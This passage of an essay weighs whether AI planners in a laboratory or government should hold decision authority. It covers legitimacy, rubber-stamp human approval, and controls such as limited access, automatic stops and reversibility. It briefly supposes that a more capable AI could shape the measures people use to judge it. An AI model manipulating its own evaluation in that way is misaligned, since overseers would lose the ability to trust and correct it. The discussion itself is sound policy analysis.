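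Rost separates reasoning people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems may solve the first problem, but Rost thinks the second would require a new theory of legitimate government.

People already accept some decisions they can't understand. A patient rarely understands a surgeon's reasoning, but can ask how many earlier patients recovered. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority allows this, because it requires only that following the authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost considers this account the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but warns that a much more capable system could influence the measures by which people judge it. The laboratory would face a problem sooner, because an AI system can build a record on toxicity within weeks but would need decades to build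 one on ten-year strategies.

Rost also answers the objection that the argument is circular because it applies standards from democratic theory to a system defined as beyond human understanding. Existing institutions get mixed results when judged by the same standards, so the standards don't condemn everything. This reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether people should keep those standards if the alternative governs much better. The argument also concerns a single AI system with power over a society, and several systems that check one another might avoid some of the problems.

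### Keeping people at a cost

Safety can justify keeping human planners even if their plans are worse. Suppose an AI planner would raise the laboratory's chance of finding a drug from 40% to 50%. Keeping human planners then means losing an average of a tenth of a drug per project. If the AI planner also adds a risk of a disaster as bad as losing 100 drugs, people are worth keeping whenever that risk is above 0.1% per project. Nobody can measure such a small risk, so the choice depends heavily on how dangerous one believes AI planners are.

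The right to decide is separate from the ability to forecast and plan. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that knowing more gives someone the authority to rule. Communities may also value governing themselves even when somebody else would do it better. Both points matter a lot for a government and less for a private laboratory, because few patients care who chose the order of its experiments.

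Even if AI systems become perfect forecasters, people still have a role in choosing goals, because that choice depends on values. For example, knowing how many lives a last-resort hospital drug and a cheap pill would each save doesn't settle which one to aim for. People may want to make that choice themselves, even if an AI system could predict what they would choose.

All three reasons assume that people actually make the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who must approve every AI decision either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less safe competitor. A committee that approves plans it can't judge is no longer planning. It would catch no dangerous plans, and its signature would mislead the public about who had decided. Drexler's open agency has the same weakness if people can't tell which AI-written plans are better.

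The laboratory could accept only plans that its committee can understand. This would keep people in charge, but it may give up much of the benefit of using AI. As Rost points out, an AI system whose advantage comes from reasoning that people can't do loses that advantage if it has to reason as they do.

An institution could also let an AI system plan and rely on controls that don't require people to understand the strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest giving AI systems access only to what each task needs, stopping them automatically at set safety thresholds, and making their actions reversible. A committee can cut an AI planner's budget without knowing why the planner prioritized proteins. These controls may prevent some disasters, but people who rely on them supervise the planner instead of planning themselves.

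Competition will make it hard to stay with the first option. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197* (2026), opposes handing the future over to AI but expects very strong pressure to do so, and adds that ruling it out isn't a plan. Rost describes how this could happen in steps that each seem reasonable, as people delegate one more task wherever the AI system has done well. The laboratory's committee could set a practical limit by keeping only the decisions for which it can say beforehand what evidence would change its mind. For example, it has already handed over a decision if it has to ask the AI planner whether eight months without a hit is a bad sign.
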